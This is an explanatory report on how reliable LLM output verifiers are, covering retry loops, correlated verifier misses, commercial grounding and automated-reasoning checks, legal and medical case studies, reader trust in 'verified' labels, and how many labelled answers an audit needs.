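When a verifier flags an answer, the system can generate and check another. This mostly gives readers more answers without making those answers more reliable. A developer can also require every answer to pass several verifiers, but verifiers tend to miss the same errors, so adding more helps less than it would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, five verifiers that each miss 30 percent of errors would together let through only 0.24 percent.

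### The retry loop

A retry loop has three steps:

1. The generator writes an answer.
2. The verifier checks it.
3. If the answer passes, the system returns it. Otherwise the system discards it and goes back to step 1, up to a set number of attempts.

Suppose a generator gets a hard question wrong 90 percent of the time, and the verifier misses 30 percent of its errors and flags 10 percent of its correct answers (all invented figures). On each attempt, the chance that a wrong answer passes is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the chance that a correct one passes is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Whichever attempt the loop stops at, the chance that the returned answer is wrong is:

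0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09) = 75 percent

This is the same residual error rate as for a single check. The verifier reduces the error rate from 90 to 75 percent, and retrying doesn't reduce it further, because each new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the first and the verifier is as likely to miss the error. More attempts only make the system more likely to return an answer.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer |
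|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| 2 | 15% | 44% | 41% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 25% | 74% | 1% |

With one attempt, the system usually returns no answer and can refer the question to a person. With ten attempts, it nearly always returns an answer, but about three in four of those answers are wrong.

Retrying also favours errors that the verifier can't detect. If a reader asks about Drug X in pregnancy, the generator might first write answer D, "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry", which a good verifier blocks. If it then writes answer E, a verifier that checks only stated claims passes it, and the reader gets a subtler version of the same false reassurance.

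False alarms can repeat as well. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight attempts at the same mathematics question. The eight verdicts were therefore worth only about 1.7 independent ones, since 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7. In most of these errors, the verifier appears to have rejected a correct answer because of how the generator wrote it. The correlation was much higher for errors on answers such as fractions and square roots than for errors caused by simple formatting differences. If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, any answer that a retry loop returns will be wrong.

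### Why later attempts are less reliable

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, appear to have been the first to set out this limit clearly. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the few tests that come with each task as the verifier, and the much larger test sets from extended versions of the collections to judge whether a program was really correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

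Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely than those from stronger models to fail the extended tests. For many weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match that accuracy.

The chance that a passing answer is wrong stays the same from one attempt to the next on a single question, but it rises across a mixed set because the easy questions pass early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58 percent of the tasks were easy, and the model got them right 87 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the rest. The tests passed all of the correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. By these figures, 16 percent of the programs that pass on the first attempt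 are wrong, rising to 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each miss a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all. The decline was much slower for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why. Questions put to a chatbot will have a different mix of difficulty, but the pattern suggests allowing one or two retries and then sending the question to a person.

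It also affects the "verifier gain" that Lu and colleagues use to predict how much a retry loop will help. They calculate this gain from first attempts, so it is probably too optimistic for a loop that keeps retrying hard questions. They tested it on 144 generator-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per question, and the predicted and actual gains were correlated. The correlation shows that the measure ranks pairs well, but it could still overstate the gain for most of them.

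### A replication that seems to disagree

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same programs along with other public data, and gives an exact formula for a single question:

chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes, whether or not it is correct. As N grows, the second part approaches 1, so the result can never exceed a / s. In the hard case above, that limit is 0.09 / 0.36, or 25 percent.

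The ceiling on accuracy can be far below what the generator is capable of. Llama-3-8B eventually produced at least one correct answer for 98 percent of the problems in one mathematics set, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 percent.

Iyengar also reports replicating a result from Stroebl and colleagues. Across 17 models, wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests, with miss rates ranging from 1.5 percent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 comparison of weak and strong models, which concerned the residual error rate, because that rate also depends on how often the generator errs. Suppose the weak model gets 90 percent of tasks wrong and the strong one 10 percent. With these miss rates and no false alarms, about 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with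 about 3 percent of the strong model's.

For verifiers that produce a score, the higher miss rate depended on the threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, and found that with a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher overall, whether right or wrong. Developers should therefore reset the threshold when they upgrade the generator, though they can't do this with a fixed set of tests, which has no threshold.

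### Giving the verdict back to the generator

Some systems give the verifier's verdict and explanation to the generator so it can revise its answer. This might help when the verifier catches an error, but when it misses one, the generator gets feedback that its wrong answer is right. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds on their medical image questions, using the same small model as generator and verifier. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

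### Verifiers in series

The calculation at the start of this section multiplied the miss rates of five verifiers, which is correct only if they err independently. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026) analyzes the case where they don't. In its model, each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check, and the answers that pass the first check are mostly those with a high chance of passing the next.

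Suppose that half of 1,000 wrong answers have a 10 percent chance of passing each check, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. The first check misses 300 of them, or 30 percent. But 250 of those 300 have a 50 percent chance of passing again, so the second check misses 130, or 43 percent of the errors that reach it. After a third check, 63 remain. If all 1,000 had the same 30 percent chance of passing each check, 27 would remain after three.

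Let c be the share of answers that are correct before checking, and α a wrong answer's chance of passing one check. If there are no false alarms, the share of answers that are correct after passing k checks is:

reliability = c / (c + (1 − c) × average of αᵏ)

Han works through a case where half the answers are correct, a single check misses 30 percent of errors, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The last column, calculated from Han's formulas, shows the share of remaining errors that the latest check misses.

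| Checks | Reliability if errors were independent | Reliability with correlation | Miss rate of the latest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 86% |

A developer who measured one verifier and assumed the checks were independent would expect five checks to give 99.8 percent reliability, but would get 95.3 percent. The share of wrong answers would be about 20 times what the developer expected.

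If the verifiers share a blind spot, some errors pass every check, no matter how many are added. The average of αᵏ then can't fall below these errors' share of all errors, which limits reliability. If half the answers are correct and 10 percent of the errors always pass, reliability can't exceed 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10), or 90.9 percent. Answer E is such an error when the verifiers check only stated claims.

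When checks raise false alarms, adding more of them can make answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, a single check passes 67 percent of correct answers on average, and some correct answers are more likely to pass than others. Reliability peaks at 78.7 percent after five checks and falls to 62.3 percent after 20. By then the checks have removed nearly all the correct answers, but the errors most likely to pass are still there.

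False alarms raise the residual error rate in a retry loop just as they do with a single check. This contradicts Han's suggestion that if the system can retry, false alarms only slow it down and don't reduce reliability.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data. After fitting it to eight verdicts per simulated error, Han predicted 95.4 percent reliability for five checks, and the true figure was 95.3 percent. This shows the method works if errors behave as the theory assumes, but real errors may behave differently.

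Iyengar provides some evidence from real verifiers, although it comes from majority votes rather than from requiring every check to pass. Eight language-model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, only about 15 percent would have been accepted by that many. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct ones from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so the returned answers were about as reliable as before.

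On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a majority vote over nine verdicts accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Voting makes the more likely verdict on an answer even more likely, so it helps most when only a few of the verdicts would accept a typical wrong answer.

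### When two verifiers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two verifiers both miss the same error:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With miss rates of 20 and 10 percent and a correlation of 0.36, the result is:

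0.20 × 0.10 + 0.36 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 6.3 percent

A developer could try to reduce this by choosing a second verifier that is either less correlated with the first or more accurate.

| Second verifier | Miss rates | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Less correlated | 20% and 10% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| More accurate | 20% and 5% | 0.36 | 4.1% |

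The miss rates in this example are invented, but Gorbett and colleagues did find that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families. They had 15 open models judge fixed claims, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", from five datasets, and compared every pair of models. To compare families, they used two types of probe, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

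| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared misses, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shared misses, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how many misses they shared. With logistic probes, shared misses rose slightly, partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, the rate of shared misses was 8.4 percent for both same-family and different-family pairs.

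Individual pairs varied far more, from about 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they come from the same family. Choosing the least correlated pair can lead to more shared misses. On one dataset of simple factual statements, that pair shared 4.9 percent of misses, compared with 0.6 percent for the best pair, because its models were also weak.

A second verifier still helped. It rejected 39 to 43 percent of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted, depending on the type of probe. A system that required both models to accept a claim would miss about 40 percent fewer errors than the more accurate model alone, but it would raise more false alarms.

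These results may not carry over fully to output verifiers. The models judged claims from existing datasets, not each other's answers, so the study did not test whether a model is especially likely to accept its own errors. Lu and colleagues may have found a clearer benefit from using different families because they compared a generator with its verifier, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared two verifiers. A developer could reasonably choose a verifier from a different family than the generator without expecting a third family to help much.

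### Finding shared misses without labels

Calculating shared misses normally requires people to label which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a lower bound on shared misses that needs no labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both verifiers accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and a program can count these cases without knowing which claim is true.

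Suppose two verifiers check 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. Both verifiers have therefore accepted 10 percent of the false claims, but the program counts only the six contradictions, so it reports a rate of at least 6 percent.

The other four cases could include "shared flips", in which both verifiers accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts are consistent, so the bound can't distinguish them from correct ones. For Drug X, the bound would detect two verifiers that overlook the word "not" and accept both "has been tested in pregnant women" and "has not been tested in pregnant women", but it would miss two that accept only the false one.

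The bound is less informative when the verifiers are more consistent. When the models gave their verdicts as text, the bound accounted for 71 to 98 percent of shared misses, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. After correction for that tendency, it accounted for 30 to 78 percent. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the bound guaranteed only that at least 2 to 11 percent were.

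The method also depends on pairs of claims that really are opposites, which a deployed system would have to generate. If both claims in a pair were true, the program would count an error where there was none. The method covers only the claims on the list, so it can't detect when two verifiers both miss an implied claim.

### A different model or different evidence

Han recommends verifiers that fail in different ways, and lists a different model family, a different medium or a different source of evidence as ways to get them. Gorbett and colleagues found that the first of these makes little difference. The two results are compatible, because the benefit of lower correlation depends on how many checks there are. If each check misses 30 percent of errors, Han's formulas give these shares of errors that pass every check:

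| Checks | Correlation 0.36 | Correlation 0.26 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

The lower correlation cuts misses by only about an eighth with two checks and by more than a third with five. Even with five, misses are far more common than they would be if the checks were independent. Changing the model family leaves most of the correlation in place. Gorbett and colleagues suspect this is because some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every model.

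A different kind of evidence could help more, because it can make a hard claim easy to check. A language model may overlook a bug in a program, but running the program on the right input will reveal it. Two models may both accept a wrong total, but redoing the sum on a calculator would show the error.

However, a verifier may not use the evidence it is given. In one test, Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one and had the verifier judge the same answer again. It still accepted 66 percent of the wrong answers it had accepted before, and 70 percent of the correct ones. The correct image therefore did little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

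The same models did better when asked a narrow question about the difference between two answers. An early version of this method caught 24 percent of the misses but wrongly rejected 12 percent of the correct answers that had passed. This was a modest improvement with many false alarms, but it required changing only the question.

Two different kinds of check can still miss the same errors, as a number lookup and an embedding check probably do with answer B. In the earlier test on 2,700 answers, averaging a rule-based score with a judge's score added almost nothing. Combining two kinds of check worked better on the papers written by AI agents, where nearly every number that both a strict matching program and a language model accepted could be traced to the right result.

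Nobody appears to have run the most useful comparison, which would test the same first verifier on one generator's errors, adding either a second model family or a second kind of evidence. The case for different evidence therefore rests mainly on examples where it is clear why the second check would catch what the first one missed. For example, judges from five different companies could all pass the two claims stated in Answer E, but a single search of the source for pregnancy warnings would give a reason to flag it.

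## Verifiers in products and workplaces

Companies that sell output verifiers explain in detail how to set them up but rarely publish how often they fail. Amazon is a partial exception because its researchers published full error counts for one of its two checks. The best-known independent audit, of legal research tools, tested whole products, so it can't show whether an error came from a weak generator or a weak verifier.

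### Three grounding checks

Microsoft and Amazon both sell verifiers that compare an answer with source text the developer supplies. Microsoft documents its verifier in *Groundedness detection*, and Amazon documents its own in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, offers a similar check called HaluGate.

| | Microsoft groundedness detection | Amazon contextual grounding check | HaluGate |
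|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Summaries and answers with supplied documents | Answers with a supplied source and with the user's question | Answers with data from tools the model has used, such as a database |
| Limits | Supports English only | Answers of up to 5,000 characters; no conversational replies by default | Skips requests for creative writing, code or opinions, and answers with no tool data |
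| After a failure | Reports the unsupported text, or rewrites or removes it | Blocks the answer or only reports the problem | Adds a warning, blocks the answer or only logs the problem |
| Error rate in the documentation | None | None | One component misses nearly half of errors |

Microsoft trained an entailment classifier for this task because a language model missed too many unsupported claims when simply asked whether an answer was grounded. Developers can also turn on automatic correction. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes how it works. The system sends each flagged sentence back to the generative model along with the source. The model rewrites the sentence, or may delete it if nothing in it relates to the source, and the user sees only the result.

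A correction can introduce a new problem. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the generator answers 5 percent. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the expected correction is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but without the date the customer can't tell that the rate may be outdated. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination correction tool*, Microsoft says the feature makes answers agree better with their sources but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

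Amazon's check gives each answer one score for grounding and another for relevance to the question. If both thresholds are set to 0.7, it blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either. In one example from the manual, a bank charges 23.99 percent on late credit card payments. An answer that calls this figure a transaction charge should fail, although a check that only looked up the number would pass it. The manual doesn't list how often the check catches such errors. AWS advertised in 2024 that the check filters over 75 percent of hallucinated responses, so it would miss less than 25 percent, but that figure doesn't cover false alarms.

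Amazon's check comes in two versions. The default lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The newer version, which developers have to select, accepts more reasoning and, according to the manual, scores paraphrases of the same answer more consistently. Both versions count a whole answer as relevant if any part of it is relevant. If the application displays answers as the model writes them, a user may read an irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

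HaluGate uses three small models in turn. The first classifies whether a request needs fact-checking. The second marks each word in the answer that the tool data doesn't support. The third, an entailment classifier, compares each marked passage with the data and removes the mark if the data supports the passage. In vLLM's example, the tool data gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres and says it was built in 1887–1889, but the generator answers 500 metres and 1950. HaluGate marks both figures as contradictions.

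On its own, the second model misses nearly half of the errors, and a third of its marks are mistaken. The third model can remove marks but not add them, so it reduces false alarms without catching any more errors. vLLM gives no error rates for the three models together, but on the same answers they must miss at least as many errors as the second model alone. In its blog post, vLLM nevertheless promises that HaluGate will catch a wrong answer "before your users do".

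HaluGate also misses any error in an answer it skips, probably including the fake lawsuit described earlier. Even when HaluGate finds an error, the configuration in vLLM's examples only adds a warning to the technical header of the response. The user sees the wrong answer unless the application reads the header and acts on it.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's second verifier is for answers that depend on written rules, such as who qualifies for a refund. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

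1. Before anyone uses the chatbot, a language model turns the policy document into variables and logical rules. Experts can then test and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. Each translation has premises, such as "the visitor is a senior", and conclusions, such as "the visitor can enter".
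3. A solver, which applies fixed rules of inference, checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver then tests whether the conclusion must be true, given the premises and the policy. The answer passes only if it must.

In the paper's main example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 percent tax applies at the end. Visitors can also buy credits that cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar towards admission, but anyone who uses them gets only 25 percent off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

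The chatbot's answer fails because the solver found a cheaper way to pay. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, which is consistent with the chatbot's answer. With credits, admission is $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of that by spending $9 on credits. Adding the remaining $23.125 and the tax brings the total to $35.34. Two Claude models acting as judges, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both approved the answer.

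However, this verdict depends on how the policy was translated into logic. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the paper takes to mean the $32.125 the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the full $38.125, the visit would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can't determine which meaning the park intended.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction. The solver is mathematically sound, but the translation "may contain errors" because language models produce it. The whole check is therefore heuristic, even when all three models agree.

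### Soundness of 99 percent

Bayless and colleagues tested the check, without human corrections to the rules, on 522 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents. In 173 pairs, the answer was wrong or impossible to settle from the document. The rates below come from the published counts, which add up to 1,566, three times the number of pairs, presumably because the team ran each check three times.

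| Check | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reasoning, three translations must agree | 2.5% | 84.4% | 7.4% |
| Automated reasoning, one translation | 4.2% | 68.3% | 6.2% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts must agree | 5.0% | 71.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge, one verdict | 15.6% | 46.5% | 12.6% |
| RefChecker, an earlier claim checker | 47.2% | 12.4% | 21.1% |

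The automated reasoning check had the lowest miss rate of the methods tested. But it approved only 176 items, 13 of which were wrong, and rejected more than four in five correct answers.

The paper's headline result is 99.2 percent "soundness", which doesn't have its usual meaning in logic:

soundness = 1 − wrong answers approved / all answers checked = 1 − 13 / 1,566 = 99.2 percent

By this measure, a verifier that rejected everything would score 100 percent, and a generator that was wrong 1 percent of the time would score 99 percent without a verifier. The measure shows how rarely the whole system approves a wrong answer, but a user who sees an approved answer needs the residual error rate, which was 7.4 percent.

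Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13. It also cut correct approvals from 332 to 163, so approved answers were no more reliable than with one translation. Their error rate was slightly higher, which could be due to chance. Bayless and colleagues deliberately accept needless rejections because a wrong approval can do far more damage in a field such as insurance. This approach makes sense if someone can handle the rejected answers, but in this test they would have had to handle nearly nine in ten answers.

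In February 2026, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*. In the 2025 experiment, the check recognized 15.6 percent of correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.7 percent. The product may have improved since then, but the advertised figure looks much more like the paper's soundness score. Buyers could easily take it to mean that the check recognizes 99 percent of correct answers.

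### Correcting the rules and the answers

Human corrections to the rules helped in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who miss a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation treated the first statement as having no exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other. Before the corrections, which took several hours, the verifier missed 2 of 18 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 33 of 44 correct ones. Afterward it missed none and wrongly flagged 24. Because the test included only 18 wrong answers, the true miss rate could still be about 15 percent. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new.

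The check did best when the researchers had a language model revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using feedback from one verifier. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the verifier, the share of answers it approved rose from 42.0 to 99.8 percent, and it approved replies to all 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. With automated reasoning as the verifier, the share rose only from 10.5 to 23.6 percent, and just one of those 14 replies passed. Repeated revision had mostly made the answers better at passing Claude's check, while wrong answers were much less likely to pass the automated reasoning check.

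The solver can't check anything that the translation leaves out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy's variables cover doctor's notes but not whether they are fake, the check might approve this sentence. It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, and AWS tells developers to treat such text as a warning. But the check never blocks an answer, so the developer has to write code to respond to the warning.

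The same could happen with answer E about Drug X. If the policy has no variable for pregnancy, the check could approve the trial result and list the sentence about pregnancy as untranslated. Adding a variable wouldn't be enough, because the answer only implies the false reassurance and a solver checks only what the translation states.

### A medical-device reporting system

HAIMEDA combines exact matching with similarity scores to check reports on damaged medical devices. Sigloch and Benzmüller developed it with a German expert whose reports go to insurers and courts (*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, 2026). Confidentiality rules prevent the expert from sending case files to an outside service, so the whole system, including the small Llama 3 model that writes the text, runs on a single computer.

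Before the model writes a section, a set of logical rules checks that the expert has entered the required information. Afterwards, HAIMEDA compares the new text with that information. For dates, numbers and identifiers, it looks for a match, ignoring differences in format. For example, it accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03, but flags the device number BF-1HTJO if the original ends in a zero (BF-1HTJ0). For ordinary statements, it combines five similarity measures based on shared words and embeddings.

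Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times on real report text that they had altered by inserting errors or removing information.

| Type of content | Method | Invented content missed | Omitted content missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 17% | 10% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 24% | 10% |
| Statements | Similarity scores | 28% | 35% |

The check on the expert's input caught every missing item. Finding missing items is easier, since the rules specify exactly which items are required. Pattern matching still missed about one in six invented values. It can only compare values that its patterns recognize. As described, the comparison seems to test whether a value occurs in the input, so a real date attached to the wrong event would probably pass.

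The similarity scores probably have the weaknesses described earlier, such as overlooking a missing "not". The tests included correct statements, but the results table omits false alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many correct statements the expert would have to review for each error caught. The errors were also planted, and those the model makes by itself may be harder to find.

The expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three comparable ones without it. Total working time was 30 percent lower with the system. Writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. The longer review could mean that the expert didn't trust the system blindly, or that text written by a model takes longer to check. Six reports by one person are too few to tell which, and Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test whether the expert accepted errors too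 readily.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy AI products advertised as free of invented content. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* notes that the providers had not given hard evidence for these claims or defined "hallucination" precisely.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on more than 200 legal questions they had written. They registered their plan beforehand, which prevents researchers from changing the method to get a more striking result. Each tool hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database but far more often than the advertising suggested.

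The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support what it said. The second kind of error is easy to miss because the case is real and the link works. A verifier that only checks whether the cited case exists would pass it. To catch the error, a lawyer or a program has to read the case and compare it with the statement.

These rates describe what users receive after the search, generation and any checks, so they don't reveal any verifier's miss rate. If 17 percent of the answers a tool delivers are wrong, it could have no verifier and a generator that is wrong 17 percent of the time. It could also have a generator that is wrong 40 percent of the time and a verifier that misses 31 percent of the errors and raises no false alarms. The researchers would have needed the answers from before the check to tell these cases apart, and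 the companies don't show them.

The results are also old. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a summary of an article for law librarians and lawyers, warns that the study appears to have covered earlier versions of the products. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool, apparently after August 2025. Neither the product nor the lawyer caught the errors, though one case doesn't show how often the tool makes mistakes.

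### How people treat a checked answer

A verifier can also change how carefully people read. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied this in a university course where experts had checked the AI-written study materials. Students' accounts suggest that they relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the material themselves, which was reasonable because someone had checked it. But they trusted the person behind the label, whom they knew from tutorials, so a label from an unknown checker might have less effect. The study also warns that a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless.

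Explanations can have a similar effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different kinds of help in judging AI answers, including the full source document, selected passages and an explanation written by a language model. People who saw the explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They didn't trust the explanation more than the other kinds of help, but they did place more trust in the AI that had written the answers. This is a concern for verifiers that display a written reason for each verdict.

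Making it easy to check an answer may not be enough either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people could use a web search alongside a chatbot but still relied on the chatbot too much. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

These studies did not measure how much a program's "verified" label reduces people's own checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of related research, found few direct studies of how consumers respond to wrong answers from companies' AI advisors.

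Whether a verifier reduces the number of errors that get through depends on how much less readers check for themselves. Suppose a generator gives 100 wrong answers, and a careful reader would catch 80 of them without help. A verifier that misses 30 percent leaves 30 for the reader to find. If the reader still catches 80 percent of those, six get through. If the reader stops checking, all 30 get through, compared with 20 without the verifier. For a reader who would have caught only half of the errors, the verifier helps even if that reader stops checking, because 30 errors get through instead of 50. The danger is therefore greatest for experts, whose own checking may be better than the verifier's.

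The wording of a label or warning may matter. According to the review, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people in three fields find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. For answer E, a label reading "verified" would probably strengthen the false reassurance. A more useful label would be "We checked each sentence against the leaflet. We did not check whether Drug X is suitable in pregnancy."

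## Measuring a verifier before relying on it

Vendors rarely publish miss rates, so a company that wants to rely on a verifier usually has to measure the rate itself. Even a published rate would be of limited use, because the miss rate depends on the generator, the documents and the questions. To estimate the rate in its own use, the company should randomly sample answers that its generator wrote for real users. People then label both the passed and the flagged answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts. This is expensive, and showing that a verifier misses less than 1 percent of errors can take thousands of labelled answers.

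### Why auditing only the flags hides misses

The audit that takes the least work covers only flagged answers. It shows how many flags are mistaken, but it can't show which errors the verifier missed, because those are among the answers it passed. *MAM-AI*, the evaluation of a medical assistant in Zanzibar, used this kind of audit. A detector screened 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 re-read only the ones the detector flagged. The published hallucination rate divides the confirmed errors by all 2,989 answers, so it counts any error the detector missed as a correct answer.

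In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model checked the claims against European guidelines. Four search settings and three runs gave 1,920 checked answers. The researchers audited all 606 claims that the verifier flagged and found that 284 were wrong, while another 235 agreed with the guidelines.

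A doctor then reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing any verdicts. To choose them, the researchers had a second model recheck 300 accepted claims, of which it disputed 11. The doctor reviewed all 11 and found three errors, then reviewed 89 of the other 289 and found two. Each group has to count in proportion to its share of the 300:

error rate among accepted claims = (11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 3.2 percent

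The paper calls this a miss rate, but it is a residual error rate. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, it implies about 452 errors, compared with the 284 that the verifier caught:

miss rate = 452 / (452 + 284) = 61 percent

This estimate is rough because it rests on five errors. The paper's range of 95 to 963 missed errors gives a miss rate of 25 to 77 percent. Even so, the estimate changes how to read the headline result that only 1.7 percent of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors in claims the verifier was still flagging at the end. If the verifier also passed 452 wrong claims, there was about one such claim for every four answers.

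### How many answers to label

If a verifier misses a share m of errors, the chance that it catches all of n independent wrong answers is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 wrong answers, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An audit that finds no misses in 300 wrong answers therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For an audit that finds no misses in n wrong answers, the upper limit is approximately 3 / n.

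All 300 answers have to be wrong, and auditors can't tell which answers are wrong until they label them. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, they have to label about 6,000 to find 300.

| Wrong answers found, with no misses | Supported miss rate | Answers to label if 5% are wrong | Answers to label if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | below 10% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 60 | below 5% | 1,200 | 6,000 |
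| 300 | below 1% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 60,000 | 300,000 |

Auditing a verifier takes more work when the generator is better, because the generator's errors are harder to find. Showing that a verifier is poor takes much less work than showing that it is good. If it misses 15 of 50 wrong answers, its true miss rate is probably between 19 and 44 percent, which may be enough to reject it.

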